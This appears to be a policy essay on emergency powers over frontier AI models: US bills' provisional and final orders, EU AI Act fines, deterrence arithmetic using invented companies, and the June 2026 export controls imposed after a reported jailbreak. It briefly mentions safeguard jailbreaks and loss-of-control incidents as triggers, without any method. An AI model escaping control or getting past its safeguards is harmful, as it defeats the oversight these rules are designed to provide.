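A good clause would require officials to name the weakness, the result they want and a deadline, and let the developer choose the method. Suppose Alder's evaluator gets past the model's biological weapons safeguard in one of 50 attempts. The order could give Alder 30 days to reduce that rate to below one in 1,000, and restrict the riskiest biology questions until then. By the rule of three, Alder would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to show compliance. Alder could appeal, but the order should stay in force unless a judge suspends it, because otherwise developers would appeal to gain time.

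### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the July text, an order could apply only to certain customers, uses or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. It would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. This would prevent the developer from evading the order by distilling the model into a new one, but it would not stop others who have already downloaded the weights from doing so.

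The procedure has two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. The table shows the latest dates if the Secretary served Alder with a provisional order on 1 March 2027.

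| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Provisional order takes effect |
| 4 March | Congress receives a copy and the preliminary reasons |
| 11 March | Last day for Alder to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if Alder asked on 11 March |
| 14 April | Last full day to issue a final order, as the provisional order lapses 45 days after service |
| 13 July | A final order issued on 14 April lapses after 90 days |

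The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. An order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once Alder meets them or the risk has passed. Alder could apply to have an order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. Congress would receive a report on all these orders every six months. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

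At the hearing, the government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting, where officials use the same standard to suspend a supplier, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That seems right for 45 days, but the bill sets no higher standard for a final order, which the Secretary could keep renewing for years. A better rule would require the government to show, at the first renewal, that it is more likely than not that the dangerous ability and the weak safeguard exist.

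The hearing is also not fully independent, because the Secretary either decides the case or picks the officer who hears it. Unless it raised a constitutional claim, Alder would have to wait for a final order before challenging the decision in the federal district court in Washington. The court would then decide whether the Secretary had acted reasonably and lawfully, which is easier for the government to show than that the model is dangerous. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

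The Secretary could use this loophole to suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence in court. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but six weeks off the market could still do a lot of damage to a company in the middle of a product launch. Congress could let a court review any provisional order after about two weeks, under a tight schedule.

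Several smaller problems concern evidence. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding only "if the Secretary has published methods" for judging such risks. The section does not require the Secretary to publish any, so an administration that wants more discretion has a reason not to. The developer is also entitled to all the information behind the order, including secrets. Intelligence agencies might refuse to provide evidence on those terms, so the bill should let lawyers with security clearances see it on the developer's behalf.

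The bill's definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is also loose. It covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a lawyer could argue that the risk is "present" today even if the disaster is years away. A judge would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress could settle the point by allowing emergency orders only when serious harm could occur before a corrective order would work.

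### Other emergency powers

The SAFE AI Act would also include emergency powers. Its sponsors describe them as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. In their November announcement, the sponsors promise due process but give no time limit or standard of proof. Those are the first two points to check in the draft.

The AI Kill Switch Act would rely on incidents more than on forecasts. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by a model caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports. The Homeland Security secretary would decide in consultation with the director of national intelligence and the Commerce secretary, according to Rep. Lieu's office.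 Deaths and damage are easier to prove than a forecast, but waiting for them means acting after the harm is done. The loss-of-control trigger is more useful, because officials may be able to establish it from logs before anyone is harmed. Incidents and forecasts would work well together as triggers, with a verified incident automatically allowing a short order and a forecast requiring more evidence.

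Under Amodei's proposal for a wait of 60 to 90 days, officials would not have to prove danger in each case. They would need to show only that a model was much stronger than its predecessor before barring its use to build the next one. The wait would set a developer back most when AI was speeding up its own development, which is the situation the rule is meant for. If a new model made Alder's researchers 20% faster, they could do 90 days' work in 75, so a 90-day wait would set them back by 15 days. If it doubled their speed, the wait would set them back by 45 days.

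Developers would have an incentive to describe each model as a modest improvement, so an outside evaluator should judge the size of the improvement. The wait would be useful only if someone used it to test the model. Congress should let officials extend the wait if tests find something alarming, but require the same evidence as for a corrective order.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's training or use when its abilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not improved to match, InfoCom reports. This would be easier to administer than an emergency power if officials set the limits in advance, but as earlier sections explained, there are no agreed measures of loss of control or automated research. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams.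 Amodei rejects even a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. That is a strong objection to stopping only American companies, but it would count for little against a ban that every major country could verify.

### Limiting the agency's discretion

Anthropic's June framework offers lawmakers several ways to prevent an agency from misusing its powers. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. They could let it act only on listed violations: missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk in the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation. Or they could require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards and allow fast appeals to the courts.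 They could also combine these options.

Requiring a regulator to act only through the courts protects developers best, but a lawsuit can take months. Anthropic would allow temporary emergency measures that end after a set period unless a court upholds them. This would improve on the July text of the FRONTIER Act, under which the developer has to start the court case and can't do so for several weeks.

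The list of violations is riskier. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has found a way to use Alder's model to design a pathogen, and American spies learn of it. Alder has filed every report and its evaluator found no significant risk. If the agency could act only on listed violations, it would have no power to respond. Congress could fix this by also letting the agency act on serious new evidence that neither the developer nor the evaluator had considered.

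Any version should require equal treatment, because that gives a judge something to check when an administration restricts a company it dislikes. Officials would have to explain why they had not restricted a rival's equally capable model.

OpenAI's blueprint would limit discretion much more tightly by giving CAISI no power to block a release. This would prevent an administration from misusing that power, and a critical report might still persuade customers and government buyers to wait. But a developer could publish the weights of a model that CAISI had just found dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint relies on liability for severe harms to enforce its other duties, yet states this liability as a single principle with no workable standard. That is too little protection against an irreversible mistake. Anthropic's court procedure would control misuse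 while keeping the power to stop a dangerous release.

### The European Union's powers and fines

The European Commission has been able to use all its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can investigate a model, restrict it, or order its withdrawal or recall. It can also require new safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Before taking such measures, it can open a structured dialogue with the company and make any promises the company offers there legally binding.

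For most of these powers, the AI Act's only test is whether a measure is "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the Act requires stronger evidence for ordering a new safeguard than for withdrawing a model, though the general EU rule that measures be proportionate should limit the difference in practice. The Act gives the Commission no express power to halt training or purely internal use. If a developer trained a dangerous model in California and never offered it in Europe, the Commission could probably do very little.

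The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined if it breaches its duties as a developer, withholds information or gives false information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a required measure. It can see the Commission's preliminary findings and reply before the Commission decides. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

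### Would the fines deter anyone?

According to its securities filing, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The table compares the proposed maximum daily penalties with that figure and with the revenue of Alder and Birch, the invented research start-up. The Kill Switch figures come from Rep. Lieu's office.

| Maximum penalty for one violation, per day | Anthropic ($185 million a day) | Alder ($27 million a day) | Birch ($22,000 a day) |
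|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties: $1 million | 0.5% | 4% | 46 times daily revenue |
| Kill Switch Act, ordinary duties: $2 million | 1% | 7% | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order: $10 million | 5% | 37% | 456 times daily revenue |
| Kill Switch Act, defying a shutdown: $20 million | 11% | 73% | Not covered |

A fixed fine is a small expense for the biggest company but could destroy a start-up in a week. Courts can fine Birch less than the maximum, but they can't fine Anthropic more than the maximum for each violation.

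Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a company of Anthropic's size skips a required test and releases its new model 30 days early. If the model adds 20% to revenue and half of that is profit, the company gains about $555 million. If the fine is $1 million a day and the company stays in breach for 180 days, it owes $180 million. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $45 million. To remove the incentive, the fine would have to be about $2.2 billion.

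The EU's maximum, 3% of a year's turnover, comes close to that. It equals about 11 days' revenue, or roughly $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. But the Commission uses the previous year's turnover, so if a company's revenue has tripled since then, the limit is about 1% of its current revenue.

Even large fines may not deter a company. In July 2019 Facebook's share price rose on news that it would pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy violations, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year. Investors had expected a penalty of that size, so the rise doesn't prove that the fine had no effect, but it suggests they weren't alarmed. Small fines can even encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at Israeli day-care centres that began charging parents a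 small fine for collecting their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. Companies may not respond as parents do, but they could easily treat a fine of $1 million a day as the price of an early launch.

The FRONTIER Act's other penalties help. Anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison. An executive willing to have the company pay $10 million is likely to take the threat of prison more seriously. The Attorney General could also get a court order requiring compliance, and a company that ignored it would risk further penalties for contempt. The bill has no criminal penalty for breaching ordinary duties, though, and a court order comes only after someone has discovered the breach.

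Anthropic supports penalties that rise with worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. These would work for Anthropic and Alder but not for Birch, because 3% of Birch's $8 million yearly revenue is $240,000, which is trivial for a company that spent $1.8 billion on AI that year. A better limit would be a percentage of revenue or of AI spending, whichever is larger. At 3%, Birch's maximum would be $54 million. Better detection deters violations as much as larger fines do. If inspections raised the chance of getting caught from one in four to one in two, the fine needed in the example would fall by half. Ordinary liability would add to the deterrent if it applied even to companies that follow every safety rule, as Amodei proposes in a passage thezvi quotes.

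### The June 2026 export controls

The United States has already forced a developer to withdraw frontier models without using any of these procedures. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that senior officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 voluntarily, and that he refused, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify cutting everyone off.

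On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not identify and block foreign users and its own foreign employees in real time, so it removed public access to both models worldwide.

Critics quickly questioned the legal basis. Four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what authority the department had used and when access would return. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government and said the loss of access threatened its existence. Bullock called the authorities possibly "legally questionable" and noted that they were not designed for frontier AI. Export law mainly concerns goods, software and technical information that leave the country or pass to foreigners. People who use a model online receive its answers, but the weights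 stay on the company's servers, so it is far from obvious that online access counts as an export.

The government had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. If the jailbreak had let foreign hackers use Mythos 5's full abilities, each day of access could have led to serious attacks. Outsiders still can't tell whether the flaw was that serious, because the two sides disagreed and no public technical finding settled the question.

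The conditions for ending the controls were also unclear. White House officials first said Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, but reserved the right to reconsider. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the jailbreak.

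The FRONTIER Act would have improved several parts of this. Lutnick would have had to determine, at least provisionally, that the models presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and a narrow jailbreak might not have met that test. Anthropic would normally have had a chance to fix the flaw first, and might have done so without withdrawing anything. The order could have restricted hacking-related requests instead of foreign users. The order would also have had to state the conditions for lifting it, so officials couldn't have kept it in place once Anthropic met them. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June.

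But the Act might not have brought the models back sooner. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, Lutnick would have had until 12 July to decide, and the provisional order could have lasted until 19 July. No court could have reviewed the evidence before a final order. Legion LegalTech would have had no right to a hearing, because the bill gives that right only to the developer.

The Act also might not have stopped officials from using export controls again, because its limits apply only to restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. The weaker the evidence of catastrophe, the more easily officials could cite ordinary national security instead and avoid the Act's safeguards. Congress could close this gap by applying the Act's procedure to any federal order that restricts a frontier model on safety or security grounds.

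Informal pressure is harder to regulate. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations vetted by the White House, at the White House's request. Lau and colleagues report that the company had not planned to do so. A developer that agrees to a request has no order to appeal, and it may fear what will happen if it refuses, as Anthropic did. Congress could require officials to put these requests in writing, with reasons, and send them to the relevant committees within three days, the FRONTIER Act's deadline for emergency orders.
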